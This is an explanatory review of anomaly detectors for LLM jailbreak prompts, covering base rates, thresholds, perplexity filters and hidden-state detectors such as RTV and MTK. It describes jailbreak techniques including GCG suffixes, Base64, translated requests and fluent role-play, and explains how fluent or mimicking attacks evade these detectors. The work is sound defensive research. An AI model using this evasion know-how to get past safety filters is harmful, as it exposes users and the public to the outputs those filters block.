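# Base rates, false alarms and mimicry attacks in anomaly detection for jailbreak prompts

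## Jailbreak prompts, input filters and how detectors are scored

Anomaly detection for jailbreak prompts protects a large language model (LLM), the type of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by flagging inputs that look unlike normal use. The method comes from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security concerned with detecting break-ins, where researchers have worked on it since the 1980s. It is attractive because the detector needs no examples of the attack it should catch. The method has had two problems almost from the start. Attacks are so rare that most alarms can be false, and an attacker who knows which inputs the detector classes as normal can make an attack resemble them.

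Developers train LLMs to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a bomb. A jailbreak prompt is an input designed to make the model comply anyway, by rewording the request or adding text around it. The bare question "How do I make a bomb?" is not a jailbreak, since a well-trained model refuses it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences, describes jailbreaks that people write by hand, unreadable strings that a search program appends to the request, and prompts that a second LLM rewrites repeatedly until the target model complies. Other attackers translate the request into a language that safety training barely covered, such as Zulu, or split it into harmless-looking pieces, or spread it over a long conversation.

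*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of such tricks to two weaknesses. The first is that a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, which an attacker exploits by, for example, demanding that the answer open with an enthusiastic yes. The second is that training to refuse may not cover every form a harmful request can take. A model may have learned to read Base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits, during its general training but never learned to refuse harmful requests written in it.

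### Where the filter sits and what an alarm does

An input filter is a separate check that determines whether a prompt may reach the model. The model can still refuse a prompt that gets through, and an output filter may then check the answer before the user sees it. Some detectors use the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the prompt), so they can flag a prompt only after it has entered the model, though they can still block the answer.

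A jailbreak works only if every layer fails on the same prompt. Suppose that 60 of 100 jailbreaks would succeed against the model alone, and that the filter flags 90% of all jailbreaks. About 6 then get through. Zhang and colleagues compute the combined failure rate this way, multiplying the attack's success rate against the model by the share of attacks that the detector misses. This is accurate only if the prompts that the filter misses succeed against the model as often as the rest, which is not guaranteed. Developers also test the layers separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that the company runs in production and says make jailbreaks much harder.

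The simplest response to an alarm is to block the prompt and return a stock refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a milder response, in which a less capable model, Opus 5, answers when the filter flags a biology question to Fable 5. An alarm can also start a slower, more expensive second check or send the conversation to a human reviewer. Some responses affect the user more than the prompt. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more broadly when the system has flagged a user as potentially high risk. According to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI may also disable an account and ban the same person's other accounts. A false alarm therefore does little harm if it sends a patient's question about lab results to Opus 5, but much more if a customer loses an account over a misread prompt.

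Companies now rely heavily on such filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

### Signatures, classifiers and anomalies

A signature detector flags inputs that match descriptions of known attacks, such as a phrase from a jailbreak that circulates online. A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs. It can recognise an attack with new wording if the attack resembles the examples. An anomaly detector learns what normal inputs look like and flags what deviates from them.

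Axelsson noted in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that signatures catch known attacks quickly but have difficulty with unknown ones and need frequent updates. Supervised classifiers can detect a wider range of attacks. The biology filters that Anthropic describes are classifiers of this type, smaller AI systems trained on data that the company builds from written rules about what to allow and what to block.

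It is hard to know in advance how well such a classifier will detect jailbreaks unlike its training examples. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 with a new classifier against one jailbreak technique, the one that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic already knew the technique, so a defender can infer very little from this figure about how well the classifier would block a new one. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tests detection of unfamiliar jailbreaks by training a classifier on every type of jailbreak but one, then trying it on the missing type.

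Anomaly detection is meant to avoid this problem. It rests on an assumption that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning introduced in 1987, that malicious activity shows features absent from normal use. If the assumption holds, a defender can study normal use, which is plentiful, instead of guessing what attackers will invent. This appeals to people who fear unseen attacks more than known ones, because detectors built with other methods can't learn an attack until somebody has discovered or suffered it. But the assumption doesn't guarantee that harmless people will behave normally, and a detector that raises an alarm at everything unusual will give false alarms when they don't.

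Early intrusion detectors learned the habits of a particular user or computer, whereas prompt detectors tend to learn from a pool of harmless prompts. FrameShield, the detector in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), learns from about 1,200 harmless prompts how people usually frame a request. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the detector of Zhang and colleagues, also fits its model of normal prompts to harmless ones alone, and is designed for a defender who has no real jailbreaks to learn from. However, MTK uses openly harmful requests as points of reference, so it does not strictly rely on normal use alone. According to *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), the released version compares each prompt with 800 of these requests and 800 harmless prompts.

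### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Detectors of all these types usually give each prompt *x* a score *s*(*x*), with higher scores for more suspicious prompts. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the detector raises an alarm when *s*(*x*) > τ. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR), or false alarm rate, is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The table below uses invented counts for a test with 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless prompts.

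| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts passed | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 98 | 2 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 98% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 90 | 10 | 500 | 9,500 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 9,900 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 25 | 75 | 10 | 9,990 | 25% | 0.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 prevents 400 false alarms but lets 30 more attacks through. Moving the threshold can't reduce both errors, because raising it only removes alarms and lowering it only adds them. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the score itself. Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology questions that Fable 5 hands over to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's own tests in August 2026. The company then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests.

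Operators seldom choose τ by eye. The usual procedure starts from an FPR that the operator can tolerate, written α. A calibration set *C* of harmless prompts then goes through the detector, and the operator places the threshold so that a share α of the scores lies above it:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores *s*(*x*) for *x* in *C*

FrameShield's threshold, the 95th percentile, applies this rule with α = 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues test at 5% and at a stricter 1%, and one of their calibration sets has 200 prompts. At 1%, only two of those prompts lie above the threshold, so adding or removing a couple of unusual prompts would shift it. The procedure also gives the intended FPR only on traffic that resembles the calibration set.

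The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the threshold is so high that no input raises an alarm to the opposite corner, where every input does. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1.

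AUROC condenses performance at all thresholds into one number, which is useful for ranking detectors but can mislead when judging a filter in use. Joining the four points of the table to the two corners with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.97, yet at an FPR of 1% the same detector misses 40 attacks in 100. The part of the curve with an FPR below 1% covers only one hundredth of the plot's width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that caught no attacks in that range could still reach an AUROC of 0.99. A filter on a busy service may have to operate in that range, because flagging even 1% of harmless traffic would affect many people. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a stated low FPR, separately for each family of attacks, and keeping AUROC as a supplement.

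Neither TPR nor FPR depends on the proportion of attacks in the test. If the table had 20,000 harmless prompts of the same kind, a threshold of 0.50 would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and the FPR would still be 5%. Researchers can therefore build a test set in whatever proportions they like, and Zhang and colleagues use equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. These rates are less useful to people who handle the alarms on a live service, where attacks may be a tiny fraction of the inputs.

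The rates depend on which attacks are in the test. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the detector and changes the attack in response. Zhang and colleagues assume an extreme case, in which the attacker has full access to both the model and the detector. OpenAI tests the model against automated attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

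Researchers in intrusion detection met both difficulties long before jailbreak prompts existed. Axelsson asked what share of alarms is real, which he called the Bayesian detection rate and most people now call precision. He found that false alarms far outnumber true ones when attacks are rare enough. The table already shows some of this effect, since 500 of the detector's 590 alarms are false at a threshold of 0.50. Axelsson also expected attackers to target the detectors themselves as more organisations installed them, and he asked how well the detectors would hold up. David Wagner and Paolo Soto pursued that question in 2002 with what they called mimicry attacks. It applies equally to prompts, where the question is how useful an anomaly detector remains once attackers know what it treats as normal.

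## How anomaly detectors measure an unusual prompt

An anomaly detector flags a prompt based on a score for how unusual it is. The simplest detectors score the text alone by measuring how well a language model predicts it. Others run the prompt through the protected model and compare the resulting activations with those of known prompts. A detector called RTV compares them by measuring distances, and MTK by ranking neighbours. The methods can disagree about a prompt because a fluent paragraph may still produce unusual activations.

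### Perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well the model predicted the tokens that actually came. For a prompt *x* of *n* tokens it is

PPL(*x*) = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity covers all the tokens in a prompt, and each badly predicted token raises it. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had faced 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

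*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives perplexity scores from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd" scores 1,045. The typo raises the score more than sevenfold without changing the meaning, whereas reversing the meaning less than doubles it. Perplexity therefore measures how unexpected the wording is, not what the prompt asks for.

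The average can also hide a short burst of gibberish in a long prompt. Suppose that a request has 90 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and that an attacker appends 10 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of

exp( −(90 log 0.1 + 10 log 0.0001) / 100 ) ≈ exp(2.99) ≈ 20

The request alone would have a perplexity of 10, so the gibberish only doubles the score to 20, still far below the 137 of a harmless remark about a film. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by computing the perplexity of each short stretch of the prompt separately and using the highest value. A window that contains exactly the 10 appended tokens has a perplexity of 10,000.

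The measured perplexity depends on where the windows fall. If the filter cuts the prompt into separate chunks of 10 tokens and the gibberish is split evenly between two of them, each of those chunks has a perplexity of only about 316. If the window instead slides along one token at a time, one position will always include all the gibberish and give the full 10,000. But the filter then checks 91 stretches of this prompt instead of 10, which gives harmless text more chances to cross the threshold.

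Researchers proposed both versions in 2023, soon after Andy Zou and colleagues published an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG appends a string of placeholder tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens, keeping the swaps that make the model more likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure, here is". The search doesn't reward readable text, so the resulting suffix is usually gibberish.

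In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some of which had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. Many of these high scorers were very short, or contained code, mathematics or languages other than English. No single perplexity threshold separated the two groups well, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, because suffix attacks are long. It caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in the test set and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Because it learned from labelled attacks, it is a supervised classifier rather than an anomaly detector, although one of its inputs, perplexity, is an anomaly score.

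*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) introduced the windowed filter, with windows of 10 tokens. Both the windowed and the plain filter caught nearly all the GCG prompts. The plain filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter about 9%, averaged over the five models used to compute perplexity. The rates varied widely between models. The windowed filter flagged about 16% of the instructions with Guanaco and about 2.5% with ChatGLM.

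That spread arises because a prompt counts as normal if the scoring model can predict it easily, which depends on the text the model was trained on. GPT-2 was trained mostly on web pages that people had selected for quality, so a filter built on it compares a user's request with web prose. The defender can compute the score without collecting any normal prompts, but therefore doesn't choose what counts as normal. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies the same score to the activity logs of computer systems, but trains its model on normal logs, with past log entries as context. A high perplexity then means that an entry is unusual for logs of this kind, which is closer to the original idea of anomaly detection.

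*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that perplexities from different LLMs aren't comparable and are hard to interpret. It replaces the LLM with an N-gram model, which estimates each token's probability from how often short sequences of tokens occur in a large body of text. A defender can then look up which sequence was rare, but an N-gram model measures fluency more crudely than an LLM does.

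All these variants work only if the attack is badly written. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests a perplexity filter on emails in which an attacker has hidden instructions for Google's Gemini models. The filter did extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable text. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of several defences, a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks.

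Fluent attacks can even score as less unusual than harmless prompts. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, measured AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.53 for perplexity on one group of hand-written jailbreaks, which is no better than guessing. For another attack, which exploits gaps in safety training, the AUROC on one model was 0.007, so almost every jailbreak was easier to predict than almost every harmless prompt. An operator could catch that attack by flagging the most predictable prompts instead, but would first have to know that the attack existed.

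### Distance in the model's hidden states

An LLM processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A token's hidden state depends on that token and all the tokens before it, so the last token's can serve as a summary of the whole prompt. Detectors use hidden states in the hope that a jailbreak produces unusual ones even when its wording is fluent.

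The obvious way to measure how unusual a hidden state is would be its straight-line distance from the average of normal prompts. This works badly when some of the numbers vary a lot and others barely change, or when several rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

*d*(*x*) = √( (**f**(*x*) − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**f**(*x*) − **μ**) )

Here **f**(*x*) is the list of numbers that describes the prompt, **μ** is the average list for normal prompts, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which of them vary together. (In this formula Σ is a matrix and not a sum.)

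Suppose each prompt is represented by only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.8 from the average in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is very unusual because the two numbers nearly always move together in normal prompts, although neither number is remarkable alone.

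If a defender used a whole hidden state of 4,000 numbers as **f**(*x*), the covariance matrix would have about 8 million separate entries to estimate. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the detector that Derya and Sunar (2026) propose in *Revisiting JBShield*, uses only 15 numbers, all related to refusal.

RTV starts from a refusal direction at each layer it monitors. The defender finds each direction by averaging the hidden states of 100 harmful prompts and of 100 harmless ones, then taking the difference between the two averages. Andy Arditi and colleagues had already found such a direction in 13 chat models. Adding it to the hidden states made a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model comply with harmful ones. They also found that GCG suffixes work by suppressing the signal along this direction.

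For a new prompt, RTV computes the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the hidden state, which is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely the two align. It does so at layers 18, 25 and 32 and for each of the last five tokens, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 numbers. The detector then computes two Mahalanobis distances, *d*₊ to the profiles of the harmless prompts and *d*₋ to those of the harmful ones, and the score is the smaller of the two:

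*M*(*x*) = min( *d*₊(*x*), *d*₋(*x*) )

"Normal" therefore includes openly harmful requests, which RTV deliberately lets through because a well-trained model will refuse them. It flags only prompts whose profile fits neither group. This makes sense if a jailbreak weakens the refusal signal without reproducing the profile of a harmless prompt. Derya and Sunar first saw this pattern in JB-GCG, a suffix attack they had built against an older detector called JBShield. JBShield looks for each of its two warning signs at a single layer, and JB-GCG suppresses one of them. At layer 18 the attack prompts had similarities near zero, between those of the harmless and the harmful prompts, but by layer 32 they had moved towards the harmful side. The median score was 2.7 for both kinds of normal prompt and 7.1 for JB-GCG.

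Because the formula takes a minimum, an attack can pass if its profile resembles that of either a harmless request or an openly harmful one. The first case is a problem with PAIR, an attack in which a second LLM rewrites the request in natural language. In the second case, only the model's own refusal can stop the attack.

RTV needs little data. Each covariance matrix has 120 separate entries, which is a lot to estimate from 100 prompts, so Derya and Sunar use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that pulls an unreliable estimate towards a simpler one. They found that 20 prompts of each kind were enough to catch nearly all the JB-GCG prompts. However, they tested only Llama-3-8B. A defender with another model would have to find its refusal directions and choose the layers again.

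### Ranking the neighbours at every layer

MTK, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, also works with hidden states. At every layer, it takes the hidden state of the new prompt's last token and sorts the bank of 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful reference prompts by their distance from it, nearest first. It then records how high the nearest harmless prompts rank and discards the distances.

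A small example with the three nearest harmless prompts, so *k* = 3, makes the calculation clear. Suppose that the sorted list begins

harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmful, harmful, harmless

The harmless prompts have ranks 1, 3 and 7, with a mean of 11/3 ≈ 3.67. The same result follows from counting the harmful prompts that rank ahead of each harmless one. Call this count *m*ⱼ for the *j*-th nearest harmless prompt. Its rank is then *j* + *m*ⱼ, and the mean rank over the nearest *k* is

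*r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) Σ *m*ⱼ

In the example, the counts are 0, 1 and 4, so *r* = 2 + 5/3 ≈ 3.67. Tehabsim and colleagues use this version of the formula because its first term is fixed, so *r* varies only with how the harmful prompts are mixed in among the nearest harmless ones.

MTK uses *k* = 10. The lowest possible value is then 5.5, when the ten nearest reference prompts are all harmless, and the highest is 805.5, when all 800 harmful ones are nearer. A model with 32 layers gives 32 values, one per layer, which Zhang and colleagues call the prompt's trajectory. If the hidden states at some layer were all twice as far apart, the ranks wouldn't change. Zhang and colleagues hope this makes the method less dependent on the quirks of a particular model, and they report results for four models.

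They explain that it should catch jailbreaks because such a prompt contains both a harmful request and a wrapper that draws the model towards answering. The jailbreaks they plotted were closer to harmful neighbours in the middle layers, around 16 to 20, and drifted towards harmless ones after about layer 22. Harmless prompts tended to stay near harmless neighbours throughout. A detector that used only one layer might miss a jailbreak if the prompt was close to harmless neighbours at that layer.

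MTK uses an Isolation Forest to decide whether a trajectory is odd. This is a general method for finding outliers that Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published in 2008. The forest consists of many random decision trees. To grow each tree, the program draws a random sample of harmless trajectories, picks a layer at random, and splits the sample at a random value between the lowest and highest mean rank at that layer. It keeps splitting each part in the same way, with a new random layer and value each time, until each trajectory is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

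Unusual trajectories end up alone after few splits. Say that nearly all the harmless prompts have a mean rank between 5.5 and 60 at some layer, and one has 300. A random cut between 5.5 and 300 lands in the empty gap about four times in five, and the outlier then has a branch to itself after a single step. A trajectory from the middle of the crowd needs many more cuts. When a new prompt arrives, the program follows its trajectory down every tree and averages the number of splits, *h*. The usual score is

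*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *c* is the number of splits that one would expect on average in a sample of that size. MTK grows 500 trees on samples of up to 512 trajectories, for which *c* is about 11.6. A prompt that needs 11.6 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only 5 scores about 0.74.

The forest treats the layers as separate features and ignores their order, although the word "trajectory" might suggest otherwise. Shuffling the layers in the same way for every prompt would therefore make no systematic difference. An unusually low mean rank can also raise the score, just as an unusually high one can. Tehabsim and colleagues found a case of this with SAA, an attack that combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful prompts ahead of their nearest harmless neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did, so they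 looked more harmless by MTK's own measure. MTK's score therefore measures deviation from the usual pattern, and a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt lies near harmful ones.

MTK classifies a prompt as normal if the harmless reference prompts surround it roughly as they surround each other. Of the 800 reference prompts, 600 come from Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of instructions. The other 200 are pseudo-malicious prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful requests, usually in their vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues included them so that a question about preventing shoplifting, for example, would have harmless neighbours. They kept only the pseudo-malicious prompts that the model had not refused.

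### The threshold and the role of harmful prompts

None of these scores has a natural cut-off, so the usual choice is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of harmless calibration prompts. This rule requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution, so it works equally well for perplexities, distances and forest scores.

It does require that the calibration prompts played no part in building the score. In MTK, a prompt from the reference bank is its own nearest neighbour at every layer unless the program excludes it, so it tends to look more normal than a fresh prompt. A threshold based on such prompts would be too low and cause extra false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore removed the bank's prompts from their calibration set. Even with a clean set of 200 calibration prompts and a target of 5%, they treat a measured FPR of up to about 9% as possible by chance.

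The published detectors don't all follow this rule, and they differ in which prompts define the score and which define the threshold:

| Detector | A prompt is normal if | Data behind the score | Data behind the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perplexity filter, Alon and Kamfonas | GPT-2 predicts it well | GPT-2's training text | Ordinary prompts and known jailbreaks |
| Windowed filter, Jain and colleagues | The model predicts every stretch of it well | The model's training text | Openly harmful requests |
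| RTV | Its refusal profile fits harmless or openly harmful prompts | 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts | 95th percentile of harmless and harmful scores together |
| MTK | Its neighbours rank as they do for harmless prompts | 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts | (1 − α) quantile of harmless scores |

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests without any jailbreak text. Every plain request in the list therefore passes, and the filter is aimed at suffixes. They didn't use harmless prompts to set the threshold, so they had to measure the false alarm rate afterwards instead of choosing it in advance.

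RTV's rule only partly controls the false positive rate (FPR). Derya and Sunar aim for an FPR of 5%, but the rule fixes the flagged share at 5% only for the two groups of calibration prompts combined. With 100 scores from each group, the 95th percentile leaves 10 of the 200 above the threshold. The filter therefore flags between 0% and 10% of the harmless calibration prompts, depending on how many of those 10 scores belong to them.

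Detectors can therefore be "trained only on normal data" to varying degrees. RTV and MTK need no jailbreak examples, but both need openly harmful requests. RTV treats these requests as a second kind of normal data, and every number in an MTK trajectory depends on where they lie.

The choice of harmful prompts can change what MTK detects. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, then refitted the forest and reset the threshold to an FPR of 5%. On Llama-3-8B, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%. On Mistral-7B, detection of SAA fell somewhat, and average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 47% to about 10%. Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful requests instead had much smaller effects on both models.

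## Why unusual prompts are often harmless and harmful prompts often ordinary

The score of an anomaly detector measures how unusual a prompt is, but the operator wants to stop prompts that are harmful. The two properties sometimes go together, as in a harmful request with a suffix of gibberish. They also often come apart:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual** | A page of equations that a student wants explained, or a question in Amharic | A request for bomb instructions followed by gibberish |
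| **Ordinary** | A shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods | A request for drug recipes, told as a fluent story |

Even a perfect measure of rarity would get only two of these cells right. It would wrongly flag the student's equations and pass the story. The story resembles a jailbreak in *Breaking the Assumptions* in which survivors of a plane crash need advice on making guns and drugs. The prompts in that audit had perplexities no higher than those of harmless text. The shopkeeper's question is in everyday English, but a detector that compares prompts with harmful ones may flag it because it shares its topic and vocabulary with questions a thief might ask.

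### Finding what is similar and finding what does not belong

The network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave an influential account of this problem in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They wanted to explain why, after two decades of research, hardly anyone ran anomaly detectors on real networks, even though machine learning had succeeded at recommending products, recognising printed characters and filtering spam.

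They answered that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble past examples than at finding things that don't belong. An online shop recommends a book because customers with similar purchases bought it. Finding purchases that don't go together would be a much vaguer task, with no examples of a right answer. A spam filter has examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity. Those are enough only in a "closed world", where the examples cover everything legitimate users do.

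Sommer and Paxson therefore expected machine learning to be more useful for finding variants of known attacks than for finding new ones. A Stanford lecture on their paper summarizes part of their advice as "classification over outlier detection".

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) provides a test of this claim on prompts. Its detector compares each prompt, in whatever language, with a fixed list of known attacks in English. On test sets dominated by well-known jailbreak templates, the AUROC reached 0.993, and the detector caught 78% to 92% of attacks at an FPR of at most 1%. On more varied attacks, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, and detection at low FPRs fell below 10%. Similarity therefore works very well for attacks that resemble something on the list. But people who build anomaly detectors are mostly worried about the other attacks. Sommer and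 Paxson's argument explains why those are hard to detect, but it doesn't provide another way to detect them.

### Five difficulties, applied to prompts

Sommer and Paxson listed five reasons why intrusion detection is harder than other uses of machine learning: the serious consequences of errors, the lack of training data, the "semantic gap", the variability of normal traffic and the difficulty of evaluation. Some of these reasons apply to prompts much better than others.

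A bad book recommendation does almost no harm. In a network, every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed break-in can compromise a whole organisation. With prompts, a program usually responds to the alarm, so a false one burdens the user instead of an analyst. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *PIDS-Bench* that a user can sometimes get past a model's refusal by rephrasing, whereas a prompt blocked by a filter never reaches the model. A missed jailbreak still has to overcome the model's own training to refuse. A single error therefore often does less harm than in a network, but a popular chatbot makes a very large number of decisions.

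Training data is easier to find for prompts than for network traffic. Companies rarely publish their traffic because it contains private information, and they can't be sure that a recording is free of attacks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) uses more than 2.2 million chatbot conversations assembled from public collections. Attacks are also easy to produce, since anyone with an open model can run an attack program. Labelling remains a problem. Nobody has read all 2.2 million conversations, and an automatic toxicity score marked about 5% of them as jailbreak attempts. A detector that learned "normal" from the whole pool would learn many of those as normal too.

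The semantic gap is the difference between finding that something is unusual and knowing what it means. A computer that sends far more data than usual at night may be leaking files or making a backup. The two can look identical in the traffic statistics, so an analyst has to find out which it is. Whether an activity is acceptable also depends on local rules, because a university may tolerate file sharing that a bank forbids.

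The analogy is weakest here because packet statistics reveal little about purpose, while people and language models can read a prompt. A reviewer who receives a high-perplexity alarm can see at once that the prompt is a page of equations. Anomaly detectors make little use of this advantage. Perplexity does not measure what the prompt requests. RTV and MTK start from hidden states, which do carry meaning, but they give a reviewer only a score, which does not show what the prompt is for. A developer could instead ask an LLM whether the request is harmful, but that would not be anomaly detection.

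Reading the text doesn't always reveal the purpose either, since the shopkeeper and a thief could send exactly the same question. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) uses the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" as a hypothetical example from online safety. The message is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless if an older sibling sends it about a surprise present. Only information about the sender and the earlier conversation can separate the two cases, so part of the semantic gap remains even if the filter interprets the text correctly.

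Variability is at least as serious a problem for prompts as for network traffic. Network traffic fluctuates widely within minutes, and Sommer and Paxson recommended measuring it over longer intervals, where the fluctuations partly cancel out. A filter that must decide before the model answers can't wait to average a prompt with the next hundred. The same chatbot may receive a recipe, a tax question, 500 lines of code and a poem in Turkish within a second, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on curated prompts often don't work on real users' prompts. Sommer and Paxson's advice to reduce a detector's scope applies directly here, because a narrower service is easier to protect. Customers of a bank's help desk ask about a limited range of things, so a request for a chemistry lecture is out of place there.

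Evaluation has improved in some respects since 2010, when researchers still relied on public recordings of network traffic that were about ten years old. Jailbreak researchers can download recent attacks and run them against a model to see whether it complies. But their test sets have defects too. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the released SAA prompts all shared one underlying request and differed mainly in the suffix, so they built 850 versions with different requests. They also checked two automatic grading methods by hand and found that the grades did not reliably reflect whether an answer was practically useful for causing harm. Their detection rates therefore measure the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful answers prevented.

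### Jailbreaks in everyday conversations

The study by Creo and colleagues is the largest test of whether jailbreaks in real use look unusual. Nearly 90% of their conversations come from LMSYS and WildChat, two public collections of chats with general-purpose chatbots. The rest include conversations from two competitions at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where participants tried to make models misbehave. Using toxicity scores, Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages were toxic (36,288 cases), as a failed attempt if only the user's were (73,941 cases), and as normal otherwise. They then compared the three groups on a more balanced sample of 103,981 conversations.

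The study used 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how well a program can compress the text and how closely each turn follows from the last. Another is the average negative log-probability that Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, assigns to the text. This is the logarithm of perplexity, the score that the simplest prompt filters use.

With three groups, the 12 measures give 36 comparisons. Nearly any difference is statistically significant in a sample this large, so Creo and colleagues looked at its size, using Cliff's delta:

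δ = P(jailbreak scores higher) − P(jailbreak scores lower)

for a randomly chosen jailbreak and a randomly chosen normal conversation. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means complete separation. The average over all 36 comparisons was 0.016, and 33 of them were negligible by the usual standard. The other three were small differences between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. Length had the largest, with δ = 0.20.

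Cliff's delta converts directly into the AUROC of a detector that uses only that measure:

AUROC = (1 + δ) / 2

A filter based on length would therefore have an AUROC of 0.60, and one based on a measure with the average delta would have about 0.51, barely better than guessing. This suggests that surface detectors would work poorly, at least against attempts by ordinary users. A detector that combined several measures might do better than any one of them, but the individual signals are very weak.

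The study's definition of a jailbreak is a serious limitation, because Creo and colleagues count any conversation with toxic content, whatever the user intended. An insult or a sexual joke can count as a jailbreak, while a polite role-play that extracts instructions for a weapon may count as normal. The study therefore found only that toxic conversations are about as complex as non-toxic ones. Mislabeling in both directions mixes the groups, which would tend to hide a real difference between jailbreaks and normal use. The data also come from conversations that people typed or pasted into chatbots, so they provide little evidence about attacks such as GCG.

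Creo and colleagues are more optimistic. In WildChat, the complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant over time while the models' answers became less toxic, and they infer that everyday attackers have reached a practical ceiling on complexity. They acknowledge that researchers could develop more sophisticated attacks that others then copy. Such a ceiling isn't reassuring for anomaly detection, though, because attackers have no reason to write unusual jailbreaks if simple, ordinary-looking ones are enough.

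The results don't show how well detectors based on hidden states can work, because all 12 measures describe the text. Two prompts with the same length, vocabulary and perplexity can produce quite different activations because they mean different things. Hidden states might therefore reveal an attack whose text looks ordinary, but they only help an anomaly detector if harmless prompts don't produce equally unusual activations.

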